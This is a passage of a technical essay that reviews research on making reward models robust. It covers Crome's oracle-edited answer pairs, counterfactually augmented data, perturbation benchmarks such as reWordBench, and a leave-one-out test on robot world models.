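To check this, Srivastava and colleagues compared the five attributes that Gemma-3-27B named for each of 50 random prompts with the five that Gemini 2.0 Flash named. Two newer language models counted the matches and found averages of 3.72 and 3.52 out of five, so Gemma and Gemini agreed on 70–74% of the attributes.

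Even that figure may be too high, because one attribute could be matched to several others. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, all five of Gemma's attributes counted as matched. But two of them were matched to Gemini's "code quality" and another two to "relevance", so two of Gemini's five attributes, "explanation" and "analysis", had no counterpart.

The mismatches can matter. One prompt asks for corrections to a short text about birdwatching. Gemma's list includes faithfulness, meaning that the correction shouldn't change what the writer said. Gemini's list has only grammar, spelling, clarity, natural use and context. With Gemini as the oracle, no answer to that prompt would be deliberately edited to make it unfaithful, although changing the writer's meaning is a serious editing error. Other prompts may supply pairs that differ in faithfulness, but only if the oracle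 lists faithfulness for those prompts.

Agreement between oracles also isn't evidence that their lists are complete, since two language models can overlook the same thing. A comparison with lists written by people is more informative. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts write yes/no criteria for the prompts in 1,147 difficult comparisons without seeing the answers. Language models that judged by their own criteria were right about 58% of the time. Giving them the experts' criteria raised accuracy by 27 points, so their main weakness was choosing criteria rather than applying them.

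People often included requirements that the prompt only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if nobody asks for them. A survey of this research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that model-written criteria tend to focus on format and length and neglect whether a task is feasible or safe. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria people had written.

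The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected hard cases, including many where the wrong answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also used the criteria for judging, not for training. Still, the omissions are a concern for Crome. Its oracle is given both answers when it writes its list, which could help it identify real differences but could also make it focus on incidental ones.

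The survey also reports that criteria vary considerably from one model to another, which seems to contradict the 70–74% overlap. The likely explanation is that models overlap more on broad headings than on specific requirements. Almost any two models will list "accuracy" or "clarity", but they may not both include rest breaks.

Methods without an oracle still need a way to separate important features from superficial ones. *DynaCF* uses rules to make superficial edits, and for mathematics and code it checks that numbers and other key elements stay the same. This takes less compute and is more predictable than free-form editing, but the rules amount to a list of surface features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant factors inside the reward model during training, and it predicted human preferences better than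 the methods it was compared with.

Crome's broad headings can cover flaws nobody thought of individually. Missing rest breaks are a failure of completeness, and a wrong date is a failure of accuracy. But the reward model receives only the edited answers, not the headings. When the oracle lowered the accuracy of the global-warming answer, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that cleared land "becomes smoother". These errors are much cruder than a plausible wrong figure or a misattributed finding. A reward model could learn to reject every error of this kind and still be insensitive to subtle ones, even though "accuracy" was at the top of the oracle's list.

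## Why might the repair stop at the attributes that were perturbed?

Research on text classifiers gives one reason to expect such gaps. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He use an example from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, then it follows that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence creates a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". But if all the edits change verbs, a classifier can learn to check the verbs and ignore the numbers. Joshi and He argue that such edits can be worse than no edits at all.

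### How editing one feature can hide another

Their model has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features. Robust features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while the relation of spurious features to the label may change in new data. In the training data, both groups follow the label in the same way:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_r, I) \qquad\qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_s, I)$$

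Each group averages $\mu$ under one label and $-\mu$ under the other, with some random variation. A linear classifier fitted by least squares uses both groups, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An ideal edit shifts every robust feature to its typical value under the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Once the data contains an edited copy of each example, every spurious value occurs equally often with both labels, so its weight drops to zero. This happened to "horror" in the film reviews without anyone having to name the spurious features.

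Real edits usually change only some of the robust features. If they change one group, $x_{r1}$, but not another, $x_{r2}$, then $x_{r2}$ occurs equally often with both labels, just as the spurious features do. The classifier can't distinguish $x_{r2}$ from a spurious feature, so the weight on $x_{r2}$ also drops to zero.

So the edits have a benefit and a cost, and the balance depends on how much of the robust signal they cover. Let $s$ be that share, and let the robust and spurious signals be equally strong ($\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$, so $s = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$). Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, on new data where the spurious features have no relation to the label. Without edits the error is 1/6. Their proof concludes that edits increase it whenever $s$ is below about 0.77, but the proof leaves out the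 correlation between the edited and unedited robust features. With that term included, the error after editing is

$$\frac{1-s}{2(1+s)}$$

which is larger than 1/6 only when $s$ is below one half. Edits that cover a quarter of the robust signal raise the error from 0.17 to 0.30, and edits that cover 80% of it cut the error to 0.06. The threshold is less pessimistic than the published one, but the argument still holds.

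The result also depends on having as many edits as originals. If edits make up a fraction $p$ of the data, the unedited feature's covariance with the label is $1-2p$ times its original value. That is zero at 50% edits, but still 80% of the original at 10% edits.

### Training on some edits and testing on others

Joshi and He tested this on two datasets of human edits: the sentence pairs of Kaushik and colleagues, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They sorted the edits into six types, such as swapping single words, inserting words, replacing phrases, and adding or removing a negation. For the sentence pairs, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples.

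The table shows the difference from the baseline in percentage points. "Other types" is the average over the five edit types absent from training. The first two columns of figures come from the paper's main results, which use one sample of training data, and the last two come from an appendix, which averages over five samples.

| Edits used in training | Same type, one sample | Other types, one sample | Same type, five samples | Other types, five samples |
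|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | +4.5 | −4.7 | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| Insertions | +4.4 | −6.4 | +7.6 | −2.2 |
| Phrase replacements | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

The main results support the model less than they appear to, because the single baseline sample happened to be a good one. In those results, training on insertions, for instance, lowered accuracy on negations from 69% to 55%. Averaged over five samples, training on word swaps or phrase replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit missing from training, and only insertions still did harm. The transfer from phrase replacement is less surprising because, as Joshi and He point out, it is a broad category that overlaps with word swaps.

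Transfer was greater on BoolQ, even though only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on word swaps from 66% to 77%, on phrase replacements from 69% to 81%, and on changed numbers from 61% to 71%, but barely changed accuracy on negations (63% to 64%). Training on negations greatly improved accuracy on negations and insertions but lowered it on word swaps and phrase replacements by two or three points. Some of these gains may just reflect familiarity with edited questions, since the baseline had seen none.

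I read these results as evidence that transfer is uneven rather than absent. The variety of edits matters. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. Adding more edits from the same collection helped less. Above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman had similarly found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) that edits helped, but no more than an equal amount of ordinary data, and that they sometimes made a classifier less robust on difficult examples.

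The harm also shrank when edits were a small part of the data, as expected from the $1-2p$ calculation. When 10% of 7,000 sentence pairs were edits of a single type, the largest loss on any other type was 1.5 points.

### How edits can strengthen a shortcut

Edits can also introduce regularities of their own. In ordinary sentence-pair data, a second sentence containing "not" is usually a contradiction. Workers creating contradictions often inserted a negation, which linked the word to the label even more closely in the edited data. Joshi and He tested classifiers on sentences that contain a negation but don't contradict anything. Training on edits instead of ordinary examples lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one such test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another.

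The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows". The tests couldn't show any further damage from this, because both classifiers already scored below 10% on the examples designed to expose this shortcut.

A language model that edits answers could cause the same problem. If it usually makes an answer less cautious by deleting "consult a doctor", a reward model can learn to detect that phrase rather than unsafe advice.

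### A more optimistic account and a proposed remedy

Joshi and He present their analysis as a complement to the earlier *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), which also uses a linear model. In that model, a classifier relies on spurious features when the causal ones are measured imperfectly, and editing the causal features breaks the link between the spurious features and the label.

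They tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered a simple classifier's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The edited words therefore seem to contain the signal that holds up in new settings. But BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp when the unedited words were replaced, perhaps because those words also contained useful information or because BERT learns badly from garbled text. In either case, the experiment tests whether editors pick good features, not whether a classifier overlooks the good features they leave alone.

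Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, accept that the repair stops at the perturbed attributes, and call this problem "myopia". Their longer paper, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), derives the myopia with a different kind of linear classifier by comparing the direction of its weights with the ideal direction. If the robust and spurious signals are equally strong, editing helps once it covers more than half of the robust signal, which agrees with the corrected threshold above.

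Fan and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A classifier trained on the original reviews rated it positive with 99% confidence. After training on edits, the classifier narrowly rated it negative. They suggest that editors mostly changed individual words, so the classifier learned to react to "predictable" and ignored the "but".

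Their remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. One treats originals and edits as two separate environments and favours features that predict the label in both. The other keeps the model's internal representations of an original and its edit similar in whatever doesn't affect the prediction. The remedy raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points, but the largest gain mostly recovered accuracy lost to automatically generated edits. RoBERTa averaged 90.3% on unfamiliar reviews when trained on the originals alone. The automatic edits lowered this to 81.6%, and the remedy brought it back to 87.5%. With human edits, the remedy raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%.

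The remedy recovers robust features from the original data, so it can't help with a flaw that the original data never isolates. All these experiments also used older classifiers, much smaller than today's reward models, and it isn't obvious whether the repair would work better or worse on larger models. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, training on edits instead of ordinary examples raised BERT's score by half a point but lowered the score of RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, by almost four.

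### Why preference pairs may do less harm

The harm in Joshi and He's model comes from showing a classifier the same unedited feature under both labels. Preference pairs avoid this because whatever the two answers share cancels out, as in the three-weight model. So pairs that differ only in accuracy don't change a reward model's existing sensitivity to missing caveats.

Mistaken ties can reduce that sensitivity, as in the earlier example of a slightly less accurate paraphrase. If the linear argument holds for reward models, accuracy edits won't help with missing caveats, and only mistaken ties will do harm. Real reward models share parameters between attributes, so the actual effects may be better or worse than the linear argument predicts.

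### Crome's theorem

The June 2025 version of the paper on Crome contains a theorem about what edited pairs can teach. Srivastava and colleagues make five main assumptions:

1. Every attribute, whether quality or spurious, is either present or absent (+1 or −1).
2. Changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one.
3. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of single attributes and products of two attributes.
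4. The true reward has the same form but involves only quality attributes, and most of its weights are zero.
5. Each edit reverses one quality attribute, chosen at random, and keeps all the others fixed.

Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the learned ones, $k$ the number of quality attributes, $\ell$ the number of spurious attributes and $m$ the number of edited pairs. Then, with high probability,

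$$\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_2 \;\le\; c\,\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1\left(\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all the true weights except the largest few, whose number is proportional to $k$. If no weights are left, the right-hand side is zero and the method recovers the true weights exactly.

Because $\ell$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, and about twice as many edited pairs are enough to keep that term the same size. This formalizes Crome's claim that developers don't need to list the biases.

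However, the guarantee is weak for short lists of attributes. The term $4/k$ doesn't shrink with more data. The proof takes $c$ to be about 5.7 and sets aside fewer than $k/80$ weights, so with five quality attributes it sets aside none. The bound then allows an error of at least 4.5 times the sum of the true weights' sizes, and a model with every weight at zero would have a smaller error. Constants in proofs of this kind tend to be loose, so the method may work much better than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't show that it does for five attributes.

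A clean edit leaves spurious attributes such as length unchanged, so the edited pairs contain no information about the weight on length. The proof sets that weight to zero by choosing the smallest weights that fit the edited pairs exactly. But a real reward model also trains on the original pairs, where length predicts the label, and the theorem does not cover removing a bias learned from those pairs. The theorem also assumes that the training data gives the exact difference in reward between two answers, when in practice the label only indicates which is better.

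Suppose the oracle's list leaves out a quality attribute, such as necessary caveats. No edit reverses that attribute, so its difference is zero in every edited pair, and the proof's method gives it zero weight. The theorem holds for any number of unlisted biases for the same reason: they get zero weight too. It therefore assumes that the list of quality attributes is complete and that an editor can change each one on its own. The earlier comparisons with expert-written lists suggest that oracles' lists are incomplete, and the off-target changes described earlier violate the theorem's second assumption.

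### Conditions for generalising to new answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask more generally when preferences learned from some answers apply to others. They treat preference data like data from a medical trial, with the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. A trial can compare two drugs by giving each to many patients, but almost every pair of answers is unique, so a reward model has to generalise through features that answers share.

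This works only if the label is the choice the rater would make when shown those answers, and if nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a rater sees and how they judge them. The second condition often fails when people write their own prompts. For instance, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they receive technical answers, and they also like technical answers more than other people do.

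The other two conditions are that a limited set of features captures everything that affects the reward (latent sufficiency) and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data (latent positivity). If all the conditions hold, we can predict the preference between two unseen answers from observed pairs with the same features.

In practice, features often occur together, so some combinations are rare. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs in which one answer was more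 truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar kinds of pair hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. The conflicting pairs are harder to begin with, which explains the gap in the first row, but accuracy on them fell a further 6.7 points as the correlation rose to 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. The models were small networks on top of a frozen language model, and training the whole model might narrow the gap.

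A second experiment tested whether a better training method can make up for missing combinations. Each label reflected either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt. When 90% of the labels matched, a method designed to remove the link between objective and prompt type raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 55.9% to 58.9%. When all the labels matched, the method scored 53.5%, slightly below the basic model's 54.9%.

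Perturbed pairs can directly supply missing combinations, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in one feature. But a developer can only vary a feature after identifying it, and omitting a feature that matters biases the estimates for the others. The researchers also stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model might generalise without meeting them.

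### One detector per flaw, or a link to general quality?

A reward model might do so because of its pretraining. The linear models above learn every weight from the labelled data, but a real reward model starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, including corrections, reviews and arguments about what is wrong with other texts. This suggests two hypotheses about the effect of adding perturbed pairs.

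Training may add a separate detector for each flaw. Pairs with wrong dates would then train the reward model to lower the score for wrong dates but leave it as insensitive to missing caveats as before. Alternatively, the pretrained model may already have a general representation of quality that the reward model uses too little, and the added pairs may link the score to it. Examples of a few flaws could then improve sensitivity to many others.

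A small calculation makes the difference precise. A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is a long list of numbers representing the prompt and answer inside the model. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in $h$ when an editor repairs flaw $i$. Starting from $w = 0$, one training step on flaw 1 gives $w = \tfrac12\Delta_1$. The score gap for flaw 2 is then

$$w\cdot\Delta_2 = \tfrac12\,\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2$$

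If the two changes have nothing in common inside the model, this is zero and there is no transfer. Now suppose every repair has a shared part $q$ and a part of its own, so $\Delta_i = q + u_i$, with all these parts at right angles to each other and every $u_i$ the same size. After one step on $n$ kinds of flaw together, the gaps are

$$\text{trained flaw: } \tfrac12\big(n\lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2\big) \qquad\qquad \text{held-out flaw: } \tfrac12\, n\lVert q\rVert^2$$

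If the shared part is small, with $\lVert q\rVert^2 = 0.2$ and $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 0.8$, training on one kind of flaw gives a held-out flaw 20% of the trained flaw's gap. This rises to 56% with five kinds and 83% with twenty, because the shared part adds up across kinds and the separate parts don't. Real training also changes $h$, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why training on many kinds of flaw could matter more than training on many examples of one kind.

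| | One detector per flaw | Link to general quality |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out flaws | Improve only if they resemble a trained flaw | Improve broadly |
| More kinds of flaw in training | Coverage grows one flaw at a time | Transfer to held-out flaws grows |
| Better pretrained model | Little extra transfer | More transfer |
| Removing one learned direction from $h$ | Sensitivity to one flaw disappears | Sensitivity to many flaws falls |

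In the first row, the shared part could be the editing model's style, which a reward model can learn to penalise. Its detection of held-out flaws inserted by the same editor would then appear to improve too, so a convincing test needs flaws that occurred naturally or came from a different editor.

### Evidence from inside reward models

Several recent studies look for these structures directly. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal state over answers with a given property, subtracted the average over answers without it, and removed the resulting direction from $h$. For hedging, they compared plain answers with the same answers prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the intervention, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained such a phrase. Removing the direction significantly reduced this bias in all five models, without significantly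 lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method also worked for length and answer position, but it was less effective against sycophancy and preferences for a particular model's style.

So reward models seem to represent some attributes separately from quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) provides further evidence. In two reward models, the neurons most closely associated with particular biases were mostly in the early layers, which suggests simple processing of surface features. But these biases are mainly towards features that are easy to spot. A false claim or a missing caveat takes more understanding to detect, and the reward model may represent it differently.

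There is also some evidence of a broader concept. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. Of the ten features that best separated good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the paper links four to judging whether a statement is correct. One is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". If training tied a reward model's score to a feature like that, the reward model could become sensitive to kinds of false claims that no editor had inserted.

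That would still fall short of general quality, since an answer can omit a vital warning without containing a false statement. The truth may lie between the two hypotheses, with the repair transferring within a family of flaws, such as factual errors, but much less between families. Other studies divide reward models along similar lines. *SAFER* (2025) isolates features related to safety, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests for six dimensions of preference. But methods designed to find separate features tend to find them, so these results don't rule out a shared component.

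A more direct test would measure $\Delta_i$ for many kinds of flaw before and after training on only some of them. The open-source library *reward-lens* (2026) could help, since it breaks a reward model's score into contributions from its internal components, measured along the weight vector $w$. If training on pairs with false claims mainly strengthened components that respond to false claims, that would favour the separate-detectors hypothesis. If the same components also began to lower the score for a missing caveat, the general-quality hypothesis would look much stronger.

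## Does training on some flaws help with flaws left out?

Adding pairs about wrong dates and false claims should also train a reward model to penalize a missing caveat if the pairs link its score to general quality, but not if they only train a separate detector for each flaw. To test this, researchers can leave one kind of flaw out of the added pairs and then test the model on it. Hardly any studies have done this, and several results that look like transfer measure something else.

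### What a fair test needs

To test whether pairs about factual errors help with missing caveats, a developer must keep missing caveats out of the added pairs. This is difficult because an oracle model lowering the "completeness" of a medical answer may start by deleting the advice to see a doctor. The list of attributes won't show this, so the developer has to search the edited answers. The flaws in the test should also be natural or come from a different editor than the one used for the training pairs, so that the reward model can't recognize them by the editor's style.

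The two answers in each test pair must also differ in quality. Many published tests make harmless changes to both answers and check whether the ranking stays the same, which measures robustness to those changes rather than sensitivity to flaws.

Finally, good answers have to keep their scores relative to other answers. A uniform fall would do no harm because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the training makes a reward model penalize every confident statement. The model will then score a medical answer with a caveat above one without, which looks like transfer, but it will also mark down "Paris is the capital of France". To detect this, the test needs to include good answers that neither need nor contain a caveat.

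### Training on paraphrases

The best-known evidence of transfer in reward models doesn't meet the second condition. reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues, consists of RewardBench pairs altered in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding a made-up Twitter handle. Others imitate everyday noise, with typos, paraphrases, or text translated into Spanish and back five times. The rest are specific to code, mathematics or safety. One of these adds the comment "# bad" to the end of every line of the correct program and "# good" to the end of every line of the faulty one.

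The researchers tested ten leading reward models and found that accuracy fell sharply, in many cases to below chance. Seven of the ten score each answer separately, and the most accurate of those seven no longer ranked first among them under 18 of the 28 alterations.

They then tried to repair a reward model using only one kind of alteration, the paraphrase. Their training data consisted of single answers with human ratings, not pairs. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss was

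$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term fits the rating. The second serves the same purpose as a tie pair, with strength $\alpha = 10$.

The first two columns of figures in the table show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under alterations other than paraphrasing. The last two show how the new training changed accuracy on the original pairs and on all the altered pairs.

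| RewardBench section | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, paraphrase training | Change on original pairs | Change on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 8.3 | −3.1 | +4.3 |
| Hard chat | 17.1 | 8.9 | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Safety | 9.1 | 5.8 | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 16.6 | −1.7 | +3.2 |

The losses shrank in every section, and nearly halved in the two chat sections, although the model had never trained on quotation marks, typos or jailbreaks. The training hardly changed the loss from paraphrasing, the one alteration the model had trained on, in hard chat (6.6 to 6.4 points) or reasoning (4.9 to 5.5), so in those sections the model improved more on the alterations it hadn't seen.

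However, a model's accuracy can also drop less because it did worse on the original pairs. A model that guesses, for example, is right half the time before and after any alteration, so its accuracy doesn't drop at all. Lower accuracy on the original pairs accounts for part of the smaller drop here, and for all of it in the safety section, where accuracy on the altered pairs fell too. Wu and colleagues reply that models may have adapted to RewardBench, which would make accuracy on altered pairs the better guide. By that measure, three sections improved by three or four points and safety got worse. They suggest that safety suffered because the training data had no explicit safety examples, but reasoning improved even though the data had no explicit code or arithmetic either.

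So training on one harmless change did help with others. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which the next section covers, also reports smaller losses under four perturbations. This transfer isn't very surprising, because typos, paraphrases and stray quotation marks don't change the meaning, so a model that relies less on exact wording will be less affected by all of them. We don't know whether some equally general change would help a model detect false claims, missing caveats and unsafe advice, and we can't find out from paraphrase training.

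### Crome on altered answers

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome in the same way. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so the Crome team rebuilt it after consulting them. The team reported results for 23 alterations, none of which Crome's training deliberately includes.

With the pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, by an average of 9.1 points. (Another table in the paper implies 8.0, apparently because it averages three training runs.) A few alterations account for much of that average, and the median gain was 5.6 points. The two largest gains, of 50.7 and 50.1 points, were for jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in instructions to ignore all rules. The next largest were for another jailbreak (28.0) and for swapping the format of mathematical answers (24.5). For most of the others, such as stray usernames, typos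 and odd punctuation, the gain was three to eight points.

Crome was already 5.3 points ahead of RRM on unaltered RewardBench pairs, so its lead of about five points on the altered pairs in reWordBench doesn't show extra robustness. Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy fell between the two benchmarks by 21.75% for the untreated model, 21.54% for RRM and 19.78% for Crome. Crome is therefore only slightly less fragile than the others, and much of its lead on reWordBench comes from being more accurate on unaltered pairs.

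The exception is appended code, where Crome did 31.1 points worse than RRM. This alteration appends the faulty program to the correct one and the correct program to the faulty one, so both answers contain the same code in opposite orders. Each program stops at its "return" statement, so the added code never runs and the ranking should stay the same. Perhaps Crome's edits made the model more alert to faulty code anywhere in an answer, including code that never runs.

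That explanation is incomplete, because the result depends heavily on the model. With a pairwise reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, Crome scored 19.8 points higher than RRM on appended code. With Gemma-2-9B as a Bradley-Terry model, the two were nearly equal on appended code (+0.6), but Crome scored 18.9 points lower than RRM when every line of both programs ended with "# bad". Transfer to harmless changes is common in these results, but nobody could have predicted the exceptions from the training pairs.

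Even a perfect score on reWordBench would not show whether training on some flaws helps with flaws left out, because the altered pairs contain the same flaws as the original ones. A faulty program with quotation marks around it, for example, is faulty for the same reason as before. The results are evidence that Crome mostly stays sensitive to those flaws when the text is presented differently, but not that it became sensitive to a new kind of flaw.

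### Do weaknesses come in families?

If a reward model's weaknesses tended to occur together, repairing some of them might well repair others. *Reward Auditor* provides data on whether they do, again for harmless changes. The researchers applied ten alterations to the chat questions from RM-Bench and measured how much each of 26 reward models lost confidence in the better answer, where confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. For each model and alteration, they divided the average loss by its standard deviation to get an effect size.

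They describe the weaknesses as highly idiosyncratic, meaning each model has its own pattern. One can also calculate from their published effect sizes whether models with one weakness tend to have another. A correlation of 1 would mean two weaknesses rise and fall together perfectly across the 26 models, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

| Two harmless changes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stray username in the prompt, stray web link in the prompt | 0.87 |
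| Longer answers, answers with more structure | 0.88 |
| Synonyms, translation into another language | 0.79 |
| Stray username in the prompt, longer answers | −0.40 |
| Synonyms, longer answers | −0.33 |

The effects of similar changes are closely related, but those of dissimilar changes aren't. In an extreme example, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the largest effect sizes for longer and more structured answers (0.77 and 0.91), but usernames and links didn't lower its confidence at all.

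Several of the 26 models share a developer or started from the same version of Llama, which could inflate the correlations. The correlations also describe weaknesses the models already had, not the effects of a repair. Still, they make it doubtful that reward models have one general level of robustness. They fit better with separate families of weakness, where a repair might spread within a family but not much further.

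### Clues from RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is closer to a test of sensitivity, because its wrong answers contain several kinds of real flaws. Srivastava and colleagues tested the untreated model, RRM and Crome on it. Guessing scores about 25% in every row except the last.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Untreated | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74% | 55.79% | 65.26% |
| Safety | 54.89% | 57.33% | 66.67% |
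| Focus (off-topic answers) | 58.59% | 75.15% | 73.94% |
| Precise instructions | 33.75% | 37.50% | 31.87% |
| Mathematics | 63.93% | 66.12% | 61.75% |
| Ties (several right answers) | 77.94% | 79.90% | 81.86% |

The gains mostly match what the added pairs contained. RRM, which adds answers borrowed from other questions, gained by far the most on off-topic answers, but its factuality score fell. Crome, which adds edited answers, improved on factuality. It also improved on off-topic answers, possibly because it adds pairs labelled as ties under unrelated questions. Neither method helped much with mathematics, and Crome scored slightly below the untreated model on both mathematics and precise instructions.

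We'd expect this if the added pairs mainly repair insensitivity to the flaws they vary. But Crome's oracle could choose any attribute for any prompt, so none of these flaws was deliberately left out of the training data. Some of the oracle's edits may well have broken precise instructions or introduced mathematical errors.

The two falls are also small. Crome got three fewer right of the benchmark's 160 questions on precise instructions, and four fewer of its 183 on mathematics. These differences are too small to show that the edits damaged either ability, though the edits didn't improve them. Factuality, by contrast, rose by 31 questions out of 475 and safety by 53 out of 450.

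Whether the repair appears to extend to mathematics depends on the benchmark. The same kind of Crome model beat the untreated one by 8.5 points on the reasoning section of the original RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code, but the RewardBench 2 results suggest that the repair did not extend to mathematics.

### A direct test, on robots

A brief search found no published experiment that leaves one attribute out of the pairs added to a language reward model's training data and then tests the model on that attribute. The closest experiment is on robot world models, which predict what will happen if a robot makes certain movements. Some of these models also output a value, a number meant to be higher when the movements will complete the task. This value corresponds to a reward model's score, but the input is images and movements instead of text.

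Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *World Models Dream of Success* that such models are insensitive to failure. A publicly released model gave an average value of 0.601 to 484 failed movements in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, and 0.603 to the successful versions of the same movements.

Their repair, CureWM, closely resembles counterfactual data augmentation. They start with a recording in which the robot succeeds and change its movements only from a certain moment on, for instance by weakening its grip or tilting its wrist. They repeat this at several severities and run each altered movement in a simulator to see whether it fails. The simulator replaces the language model that judges edited answers in a method like Crome. This check matters a great deal because 580 of the 822 altered recordings that they added to the training data still succeeded, so labelling every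 alteration "worse" would have been wrong 71% of the time.

Xu and colleagues measured two things. Value optimism is the share of failing movements that get a value above 0.5. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful movement $a^+$ gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one $a^-$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(V(a^+) > V(a^-)\big)$$

On new recordings with the same kinds of alteration as in training, the model trained on altered data had a value optimism of 30%, compared with 80% for a model trained for equally long on the original data alone. Its AUROC was 0.743, compared with 0.495 for the other model; a model that can't distinguish success from failure scores 0.5. However, its rate of false alarms, which are successful movements with a value of 0.5 or less, was higher, at 38% compared with 31%.

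### Leaving out one kind of failure

The researchers then removed one kind of alteration at a time from the added data, trained two models without it, and tested them on failures of the missing kind. They report two groups of test failures separately, but the table combines them. It shows value optimism, so lower is better.

| Kind of failure left out | Number of test failures | Released model | First new model | Second new model |
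|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient grip | 56 | 71% | 36% | 29% |
| Premature release | 67 | 72% | 33% | 40% |
| Contact oscillation (shaking on contact) | 32 | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Wrist tilt | 57 | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Carry slip (object slips in transit) | 7 | 29% | 14% | 14% |

Value optimism for grip and release fell by about half in models that had never trained on those alterations, which suggests that training on some flaws helps substantially with others. A model trained on all the kinds of alteration had a value optimism of 17% across the same pool of failures, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that model had trained on those recordings.

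Training on the five other kinds of failure did not improve AUROC for wrist tilt, though including wrist tilt in the training data raised it from 0.41 to 0.72. The result for contact oscillation is harder to interpret. Even direct training on it left AUROC at about 0.5, so there was little reason to expect training on other failures to help. Carry slip has too few test cases to support a conclusion.

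A weak grip and an early release both make the robot lose hold of the object. When Xu and colleagues left one of these flaws out of the training data, the other was still included. A tilted wrist is a different kind of mistake. My interpretation, not the paper's, is that training helped with left-out flaws similar to those in the training data, but not with different ones. The correlations between reward models' weaknesses would suggest the same pattern.

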